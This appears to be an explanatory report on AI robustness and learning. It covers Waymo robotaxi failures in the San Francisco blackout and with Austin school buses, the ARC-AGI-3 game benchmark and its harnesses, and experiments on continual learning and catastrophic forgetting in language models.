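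*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Most reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because stopping new rides didn't remove the cars already on the streets.

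The software had handled dark traffic signals before, and their meaning had not changed. But it now faced many of them at once, along with crowded streets and busy phone lines. The fleet could block city streets even if each car did exactly what had worked in earlier outages.

Judging by the 7,000 crossings, perception and the four-way-stop rule seem to have mostly worked. Waymo blames the backlog of requests, which is a failure of the support system. But the backlog caused so much disruption because another rule kept each car where it was until somebody answered. If cars had pulled over after a minute without a reply, the same delay might have blocked far fewer streets. The industry's "level 4" label is for cars that need no human help within their permitted area. Smith argues that a system may not deserve that label if it pauses in a live traffic lane when a human driver would not.

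Outsiders can't work out how many stops each failure caused. Waymo says the 1,593 stops include ordinary waits in traffic and that experts would have to review them one by one. The city has asked where each stop happened and how long it lasted, information that Waymo treats as confidential.

### Preparing cars between drives

Developers can prepare for rare events by collecting more data. Waymo planned to begin in Tokyo by having people drive its cars to gather data, according to a news report cited in the 2026 paper *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. Monitoring cars already in service also helps, and Waymo found the first known case of the school bus fault this way.

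Engineers can use simulation to test events that are too rare to wait for on the road. They rebuild a real encounter in software and vary it, for example by moving the bus, hiding its lights behind a van or having a child run back for a bag. If a fault appears in one encounter out of 1,000, a test of 100 encounters has a 90% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Testers need about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and they can easily run that many in a simulator, whereas collecting them on the road would be very slow.

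However, a simulator only tests what its designers include. A single car at a dark signal would probably have passed every test, so to find the failure in San Francisco, engineers would have had to simulate hundreds of cars together with the remote assistants and their queue. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, as Insurance Journal reported in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

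A software update then delivers the correction to every car. This is a big advantage over human drivers, who have to learn one at a time, but an update can spread a fault just as easily. The release that caused cars to drive past school buses reached the fleet the same way as the one that corrected the fault.

Waymo sometimes limits where its cars go until a fix is ready, which keeps them away from an unfamiliar situation but doesn't teach them to handle it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a May 2026 software recall, which Waymo issued because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. In the interim, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. In July, it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) because cars might drive at speed through freeway construction zones. Waymo said the cars may have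 failed to recognise the zones or put too high a priority on avoiding other hazards. It restricted freeway driving while it worked on new software.

### Adapting during a drive

Without a software update, a car can respond to what its sensors detect. It can slow down for a cyclist, turn back from a closed street, stop or ask for help. It could also use what it detected in the last few minutes. If a car has just crossed four dark signals, the fifth is probably dark because of a power cut, so the car should need less confirmation. Waymo hasn't said whether its cars used such evidence in December, but the large number of confirmation requests suggests that they made little use of it.

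Since then, Waymo has added a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and reduces their requests, from 22 a minute to 14 in the invented example. Once the feature is installed, staff can mark a region during a drive without changing the software, much as a user adds a note to a language model's input. Somebody first has to notice the power cut, so the company has also added alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

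Of these remedies, only remote assistants bring human judgement to a car during a drive. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 of them for about 3,000 cars in March, or one for every 43 cars even if they all worked at once. Waymo told the city it can put more on duty when demand rises. More staff would shorten the queue in a power cut, but they wouldn't help if the phone network also failed or if an assistant gave a wrong answer like the one in Austin.

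### Crashes compared with human drivers

Neither episode shows that Waymo's cars crash more often than people do. Waymo's latest comparison covers more than 270 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The company counts its crashes regardless of fault and compares them with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. It publishes the differences and percentages, from which one can work out approximate totals:

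| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment | 435 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,025 | 185 | 82% |

Three serious crashes are too few to give a precise percentage. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The comparison with an average driver also somewhat favors the robotaxis, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

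An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets but a higher rate in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The gap between 68% and Waymo's own figures may come partly from the kind of crash counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles in which Waymo's rate was 80% lower for crashes with injuries but only 55% lower for police-reported crashes.

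Crash totals capture little of what went wrong in Austin and San Francisco. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault, and crash totals don't include delays, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. An average over ordinary driving also can't measure effective robustness, which is whether the cars do better or worse in unusual conditions than their usual record predicts.

### What incident counts can show

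An incident report can prove that a failure is possible and sometimes explain how it happened. To work out how common the failure is, we also need to know how many opportunities there were for it. Waymo's 24 violations in Austin would be a rate of 1% if its cars met stopped school buses 2,400 times, or 0.1% if they met them 24,000 times. The public documents don't give the number of encounters. School Transportation News describes Waymo's total violations as small next to those of human drivers, but there are also far more human drivers.

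The number of recorded incidents also depends on who is recording them. Austin's bus drivers had not reported any of the violations, and the district discovered them only when it reviewed video from its buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A district without cameras might have recorded none. In San Francisco, the city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday, although it says its staff were too busy to record everything. The city documented at least four cases in which first responders moved a car, while Waymo knew of two.

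KQED reported Waymo's count of 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, although only 829 of the company's cars had been in the area.

An incident rate per mile is useful only if the incidents and the miles cover the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but the incidents come from several places and the miles only from California. The rate also can't be compared directly with the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the United States, because it includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police.

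## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games without instructions

Waymo's engineers can correct a fault between drives, but an agent that opens unfamiliar software has to learn how it works while using it. ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning with 135 small handmade computer games that come with no rules or stated goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions, launched the test in March 2026, people had solved every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, one model had scored 100%, though only with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning.

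### How the games work

The screen in every game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player has up to five keys, an undo command and the ability to click on a cell, and nothing on the screen changes until the player acts. A model receives the grid as text, with a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model has to find out what each key does and what counts as winning.

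The designers kept letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. A player needs only very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and things fall. A low score therefore can't be due to missing cultural knowledge, which caused the failures with taarof and gestures.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine it with new ones, so players have to use what they learned earlier. Luck doesn't help much after the first level, because ARC Prize's standard was that random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The developers also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

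ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practising on the public games is less useful.

### How ARC Prize calculates a score

For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the agent took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*, which is roughly the median among the people who finished that level. The score for the level is

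*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent scores 100% for winning the level in 20 actions, 64% for winning in 25 (since (20/25)² = 0.64), and 25% for winning in 40. ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the baseline, here 100 actions, where a win would score only 4%. A cap of 1.15 on the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions prevents a single lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The report's text gives the maximum level score as 115%, but the formula squares the capped ratio, which allows 132%.

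Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. An agent that wins the first three levels, each with twice the baseline number of actions, scores

(1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 21 = 7.1%

for the game. However few actions it used, it couldn't score more than 6/21, or 28.6%, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The overall score is the average over all games.

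Very different performances can therefore get nearly the same score. An agent that finishes every level with twice the baseline number of actions gets 25%, slightly less than one that completes half the levels efficiently and then gets stuck. The scores at launch were too low for this to matter much. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model that won only the easy first level of every six-level game, with twice the baseline number of actions, would have scored 1.2%.

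### How well people do

ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They had no special training and got one attempt at each game, with a limit of about 20 minutes. ARC Prize tested each game it kept on ten people and required at least two of them to finish every level.

"People can solve every game" therefore means that at least two people in ten solved each one. The forum user momom2 calls the comparison with AI "basically p-hacking", because ARC Prize kept only games that some people had solved and then took the baseline only from the people who solved them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The hidden games are harder, so the average score on them is probably lower.

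The objection is a good reason not to treat 100% as a typical person's score. But it explains little of the gap at launch, because even 48% is about a hundred times the best model's score.

### Three ways to misunderstand a game

In May 2026, ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

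The most frequent failure was to observe something correctly without working out a general rule. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container the right way and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By step 4, Claude Opus 4.7 knew that one key rotated the container, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply the paint. But it never worked out how to use the two keys together to reproduce the pattern, and it scored zero. The orbit model similarly predicted planets' positions without learning the law of force.

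The two models also failed by mistaking new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 took a game called ls20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and wasted actions testing that theory. The models also compared various games to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. These comparisons usually misled them because the designers had tried to avoid any similarity to existing games. Coding agents do something similar when they fill a gap in a request with the usual engineering solution.

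The remaining failure was to win a level for the wrong reason, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in ka59:

1. The first level showed two characters and two outlines as targets. The player could switch between the characters.
2. Claude saw what happened when it clicked and concluded that a click teleported the active character.
3. The level was forgiving enough that Claude won it in 37 actions despite this mistake.
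4. The second level required the player to match shapes and push things. Claude adapted its old theory into a new rule, that clicking on each target would fill it.
5. The rule was wrong, but Claude stuck to it and never recovered. Its score for the game was 2.04%.

Winning the first level probably reinforced the mistaken theory by seeming to confirm it. Checking the theory against the record might have caught the mistake, because a teleport should leave the character's old position empty, whereas a switch should leave both characters where they were. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where anyone can post results, lists a harness called Retrodict that requires this kind of check. The model has to show that a proposed rule fits everything it has recorded before it takes more actions based on that rule.

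GPT-5.5 understood ka59 better. It correctly described the outlines and the second character, but didn't stick with that description long enough to make a plan. In another game, ar25, it noticed that movements were mirrored but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Claude recognised the mirroring by step 4 and won the first level. In the second level, it discovered at step 227 that the mirror's axis could move, but then invented rules about punching holes. The two models' scores were nearly identical, but Claude tended to commit to a theory too early, while GPT-5.5 hardly committed to one at all.

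Two features of the testing make these diagnoses less certain. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so ARC Prize studied it in a separate mode that prompted it to explain its thinking, which may have changed how it played. The harness also limited what a model could remember, which may account for some of the apparent failures to learn.

### The scores from March to December

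Scores rose slowly at first. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a record score of 1.5% and a new default prompt that explicitly invited models to write notes for their next turn. Scores then rose quickly.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
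| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the newest figures come from ARC Prize's 4 December results, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% is slightly above the 79% reported in November. Its 97.7% score comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't name the harness. This is presumably an adapter score, because the table also gives Gemini 4 Argon's adapter score.

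Many recent models still do badly. In the same table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.4%, but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which ARC Prize added nine days later, scores 2.8%, and Grok 4.7 scores 10.1%. Skill at static puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at these games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the solver infers a rule from a few finished examples, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Players of the games have to produce the evidence by trying things, rather than receiving it all at the start.

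### What each harness lets a model remember

A model has no memory between turns, so the harness has to resend any information it needs about the game so far. After GPT-5.6 Sol did unexpectedly badly in July, OpenAI investigated and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record held at most about 42 grids. Claude Opus 4.7 had needed 37 actions for the first level of ka59 alone.

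It is as if a new person took over the game at every move with only a few notes from the last player. The new player can read that a key rotates the container, but can't tell which explanations the last player had already tested and rejected.

OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning in the conversation from one action to the next and received a summary of the conversation when it grew too long, a step called compaction. The model's weights stayed the same, but its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

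ARC Prize now reports two sets of results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the standard harness as one that carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

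| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Reasoning effort made little difference with the adapter but a large difference without it. A model that remembers its conclusions can mostly just act on them, but one that doesn't has to think hard every turn to work the game out again.

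The bottom row shows an odd result: on the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. With private reasoning switched off, a model may reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort the reasoning would be private and lost. The same row suggests that preserved reasoning isn't the adapter's only advantage. With reasoning switched off there should be little or nothing to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by 61 points, so compaction or some other difference in how the harness handles the conversation must matter a lot.

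The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats every company's model the same, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on it. The adapter is closer to what customers get, since OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts general settings that are available to every customer but rejects harnesses built around the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He concedes that comparisons are less equal when different companies' models use different settings.

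It is a common mistake to compare scores from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. On the standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, a gain of 55 points, which is still larger than the 37 points the adapter added.

Some evidence supports Chollet's objection to specially built harnesses. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one while looking at only three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a version of another public game but left it at zero on a different game, so a harness that fits some games very well may not help at all with others.

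### The notation that Astra invented

The notes Astra carried forward were unusually compact. In a game called s5i5, the player clicks on controls to lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. Astra referred to each mechanism by its colour number and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists three changes in the order they have to happen. It recorded the controls in the same style, writing "rotate=(49,18)" to mean that clicking the cell at those coordinates rotates something. In a different game, it used a single line to note the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

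A note like this both describes the game and explains how to play it. Claude Opus 4.7 identified what two keys did in cd82 but never connected them to the target, whereas Astra's plans list the changes that lead from the current position to the next goal. The short form also helps on the standard harness, where anything a model leaves out of its notes may be lost. ARC Prize had seen similar but less precise notes from other models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that in July Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

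In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for fighting, one for predicting the guards' patrols, and one for comparing its predictions with what happened. This last check, which Claude failed to make in ka59, would expose a wrong theory even if Astra had won a level with it.

### Fewer actions than people, at a higher price

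At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought even a successful AI would need much more trial and error. It found instead that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

The comparison favours Astra in some ways. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at length before each one without lowering its score. The testers earned a bonus for each game they finished but nothing for saving actions, so they had little reason to stop and think when they could find the answer by pressing a key. On the other hand, the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, which makes it harder to beat. Astra clearly needs less experience of a game than most people do, though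 not necessarily less effort.

The run that scored 99.9% cost more than human testers did. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 per session plus $5 for each game they finished. They tried about nine games per session, so each attempt cost $12.78 before bonuses. Even paying ten people to try a game, with a bonus for all ten, would cost about $178. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses per game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity, but it isn't fair to compare that with a commercial price, which also has to cover hardware and development.

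Cheaper systems are catching up. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition with an open-source system that runs offline and scored 72.56% on hidden games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card.

### Fixed weights and new training

Astra's weights didn't change during each game, so everything it learned about the game was in its input. Frieder's agent also learns without training any weights on the test games, and its process is easier to see. It tests a theory with a few actions at a time, then saves confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful programs in files it can read later. These systems show that an agent can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game entirely through in-context learning and saved notes.

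The best score on the standard harness has risen from 0.5% to 81.2% since March, but better notes alone didn't produce that rise, because every large step came with a newly trained model. For its competition entry, Frieder also submitted a version further trained with reinforcement learning on records of the agent's own work. A model can learn a game without retraining, but its ability to do so seems to come from earlier training.

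It would matter a great deal if that training had included similar games. A developer could have a model generate thousands of small grid games, play them and train on the successful runs. The hidden games would then be much more familiar to the model, just as drawings were more familiar to CLIP than they first seemed. The ARC-AGI-3 report calls this domain-specific overfitting, and says the official leaderboard is meant to exclude systems prepared this way. But ARC Prize can't inspect a company's training data, so it can't be sure of recognising them.

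ARC Prize believes that leading models were trained, intentionally or not, on tasks like those in the first two ARC tests. When it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles as grids of numbers, the model's reasoning included the colours that ARC uses for those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

There seems to be no comparable public evidence about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment in general terms and presents the ARC-AGI-3 score among its achievements. Companies therefore had a motive to prepare for the test, and three of them passed 97% within about ten weeks of each other. Deliberate practice could explain this, but so could broad progress, since Astra set records in software engineering, science and computer use at the same time.

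Some of the evidence suggests that practice isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games when only the harness changed, so it already had much more ability than its lower score showed. The hidden games also work differently from the public ones, and Astra's notes record details that it could only have learned by playing. Practice on similar games could still have taught it good habits, such as testing one key at a time and writing down the result. Those habits would also be useful elsewhere, but a score on these games can't show how useful.

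### What the games leave out

ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that the model is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, with a narrow format and fixed goals. It hopes to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. That test will require systems to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

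Determinism makes learning much easier. If the same action in the same situation always has the same result, one careful experiment is enough to show what a key does, and a note such as "rotate=(49,18)" stays true for as long as the game works that way. By contrast, a robotaxi's safe crossing of one dark junction doesn't show that the next will be safe. The games also wait for the player to act, whereas traffic keeps moving while a robotaxi computes its next action.

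The games also don't involve a person with unstated wishes. The goal is hidden, but the game moves to the next level as soon as the player reaches it. Someone who asks an AI to tidy their desktop gives no such signal, and may not notice for weeks that the only copy of a contract is gone.

An agent on the standard harness also keeps what it learns for only one game. Astra keeps its notes through all the levels of a game, then starts the next game without them.

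## Experiments on updating a language model after release

A developer could train the lessons from one ARC-AGI-3 game into an agent's weights so that it carries them into the next, but training a model on something new can make it worse at tasks it could already do.

### Forgetting in a model with two weights

A very small model is enough to show how this happens. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

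answer = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 0. The weights (1, 1) solve task A, because 1 + 1 = 2, but they give 1 on task B.

If a developer now trains the model only on task B, *w*₁ falls to 0. Task B's second input is 0, so *w*₂ has no effect on the answer and training leaves it at 1. The new weights (0, 1) solve task B, but on task A the model now answers 1 instead of 2. This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. The two tasks don't conflict, since the weights (0, 2) solve both, but training on task B alone doesn't raise *w*₂.

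The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. When the model trains on both examples, errors on task B push *w*₁ down and errors on task A push *w*₂ up, until the model reaches (0, 2). But the developer has to keep the old examples, which may contain people's data. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, lists storage and privacy among the drawbacks.

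A developer who can't keep old examples can limit how far the weights move. Suppose training on task B minimises the squared error plus a penalty for leaving the old weights:

*w*₁² + (*w*₁ − 1)² + (*w*₂ − 1)².

The result is (0.5, 1), which gives 1.5 on task A and 0.5 on task B, so the model is off by 0.5 on both. A better penalty would protect only the sum *w*₁ + *w*₂, since task A depends on nothing else, and would allow (0, 2). Methods that rate the importance of each weight separately can't protect only the sum, because both weights matter equally to task A.

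Another option is to freeze the old weights and train a small added module. In the example, the model keeps (1, 1) and learns a correction of (−1, 0), which it applies only to task B. It then solves both tasks exactly, provided it is told which task it is facing. The most popular version for language models is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds small trainable layers to a frozen model. *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning* (Coleman, Quarantiello and colleagues, 2025) reports that such modules can match full fine-tuning while updating far fewer weights, but still forget when trained on one task after another. A module that trains on a third task can overwrite what it learned from the second, just as *w*₁ lost its old value. Training a new module for each task avoids this, but the tasks then benefit less from one another.

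It isn't clear whether larger models forget less. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues cite evidence in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* that large pretrained models are less prone to forgetting. However, *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, whether or not it remembers old ones. The model with two weights can fit a new target as easily after a million tasks as after one. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that linear networks keep their plasticity even with many layers. Practical networks aren't linear, and some lose much of their plasticity.

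Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, paired the thousand kinds of object in ImageNet to make a long series of small tasks, such as telling stop signs from school buses. The tasks didn't get harder, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning. Networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse.

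In another experiment, a simulated robot shaped like an ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning. It improved for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed, even though nothing in its surroundings had changed. After 20 million steps, it was failing every time. Most of the units in its neural network had gone dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to an input, so training had little left to adjust.

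Replay doesn't solve this problem. Dohare and colleagues taught a network to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time and keeping all the earlier pictures in the training data. The network still ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same pictures. Continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step, eliminated this gap. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases, and allowed a network to keep improving over at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks.

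Rich Sutton, who worked on this study, has since co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments are weak evidence for this claim because they measured how well networks learned new tasks, not how well they remembered old ones.

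The experiments also used fairly small networks, because a systematic study of large language models would have cost far too much. A language model that most users abandon within months may never go through enough rounds of training to lose its plasticity. The problem would matter more for a model that a company wanted to update for years.

### Eight ways to update the same model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, distinguishes two kinds of change. A model may move to a new domain, as when a financial assistant has to start answering biology questions. Or its task may stay the same while the world changes, as when a company appoints a new chief executive.

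The researchers applied eight methods to Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, with its reasoning mode switched off:

- GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's prompt and keeps the versions that score best. ACE keeps a playbook of written advice and edits it after each batch of work. Neither changes the weights.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on correct answers.
- Self-distillation (SDFT) also trains on the new material, but uses the model's previous version as a teacher and pulls the new version towards the teacher's probabilities.
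- GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question eight times, and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average while penalising large departures from the old model.
- SDPO trains the model on its own better and worse attempts. The paper treats it as reinforcement learning in some places and as distillation in others, so its results are hard to credit to either family.
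- Cartridges has the model write 8,192 questions and answers about the new material, then uses them to train a small added memory while the original weights stay frozen.
- In-place test-time training adjusts some of the weights while the model reads an input, and discards those adjustments before the next one.

The researchers tested these methods on three kinds of change. They also tested ACE and fine-tuning on chains of tasks in web applications. The table compares the most informative results.

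| What the model faced | Notes or prompts | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, then finance, then biology | GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of it | SDFT ended at or above its starting score in all three |
| Facts that changed on Wikipedia | GEPA got up to 24% of changed facts right, but fewer of the unchanged ones | GRPO gained 1.6 points on average |
| Company reports from 2015 to 2020 | GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting future years | SDFT reached about 62% on future years |
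| Three linked tasks in Gmail | ACE raised success from 32.4% to 46.5% (32B model) | Fine-tuning raised success from zero to 40.0% (8B model) |

GEPA's loss in finance probably reflects the test's design more than a limit of prompts. The method carried a single prompt from stage to stage, so instructions for biology could displace those for finance. Each task also required its own answer format, and an answer in any other format scored zero. A harness could avoid most of this by saving the finance prompt and loading it when a finance question arrives. SDFT's real advantage is that one model handled all three domains without anyone choosing the right instructions for it, much as the weights (0, 2) need no label identifying the task.

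### Facts that change and markets that drift

To find changed facts, the researchers compared four copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Each stage had 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. They used another 50 facts that never changed to check for damage to existing knowledge. SDFT, the best method across domains, did badly here. The share of unchanged facts it got right fell from about 30% to 15%, and the researchers concluded that a method that preserves old knowledge is poor at revising it.

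The researchers' follow-up undermines much of that conclusion. Many of the "changed facts" were only edits to Wikipedia. For example, one prompt asked for the city twinned with São Paulo and expected the answer Buenos Aires, although São Paulo has many twin cities. The researchers removed such cases, wrote new questions and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. SDFT then preserved the unchanged facts but didn't learn the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

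Those gains are small, and with 50 test facts, each is worth two points. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the test facts were among the 500 in training. If they weren't, a model had no way to learn most of them from the training data. GEPA chose its prompts by their score on a set of changed facts, so it may have had an advantage if the researchers used the same set for the final scores. None of the eight methods could look anything up. Someone who needs a current fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, would normally give the model a search tool, which would probably work better than any of these updates for most such questions.

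In the company-report task, the model had to predict from an annual report whether the company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The researchers trained it on one year at a time. The model trained with GRPO got worse, as expected if the outcomes are mostly luck. When a share price rises by chance, GRPO rewards every attempt that said "up", including those with bad reasons.

The evidence for SDFT's much higher score of 62% is weak. Each year had only 50 test reports, and the 62% covers only the last future year, so it represents 31 correct predictions. Guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Cartridges was steadier, at roughly 55–58% for both past and future years. In-place test-time training averaged 46.9%, slightly below chance. It discards its adjustments after each input, so it can't build up a lesson over several years.

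### Linked tasks in a web application

The Gmail experiment comes closest to ordinary office work. An agent might have to create a label, rename it, and apply it to a particular email, and it succeeds only if every step is right. Notes and fine-tuning both helped, but the experiment doesn't show which is better, because the model with notes was four times the size of the fine-tuned one.

Before fine-tuning, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, had never completed a chain of more than one step. After the researchers trained a LoRA module on successful runs by larger models, Qwen3-8B completed 40% of the three-step chains, 20% of the five-step chains and 6.7% of the ten-step chains. A small module can therefore add a substantial skill, but the model learned it from larger models' successes rather than from its own experience. The playbook, by contrast, came from the agent's own work on 25 to 30 chains.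 The researchers didn't hold back any chains for testing, so some of the improvement from the playbook could come from advice about the test tasks themselves.

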